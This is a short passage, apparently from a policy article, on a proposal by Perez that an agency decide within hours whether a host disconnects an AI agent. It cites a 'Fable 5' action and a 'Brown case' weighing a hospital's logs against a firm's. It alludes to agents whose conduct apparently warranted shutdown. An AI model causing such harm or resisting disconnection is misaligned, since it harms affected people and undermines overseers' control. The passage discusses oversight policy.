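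Under Perez's proposal, an agency that needed six hours to decide could have the landlord disconnect the agent at hour 13. Officials moved quickly against Fable 5 in June, but they already knew which company to contact. To decide within six hours in the Brown case, the agency would need staff on duty who could read a hospital's logs and judge whether they outweighed the firm's logs.
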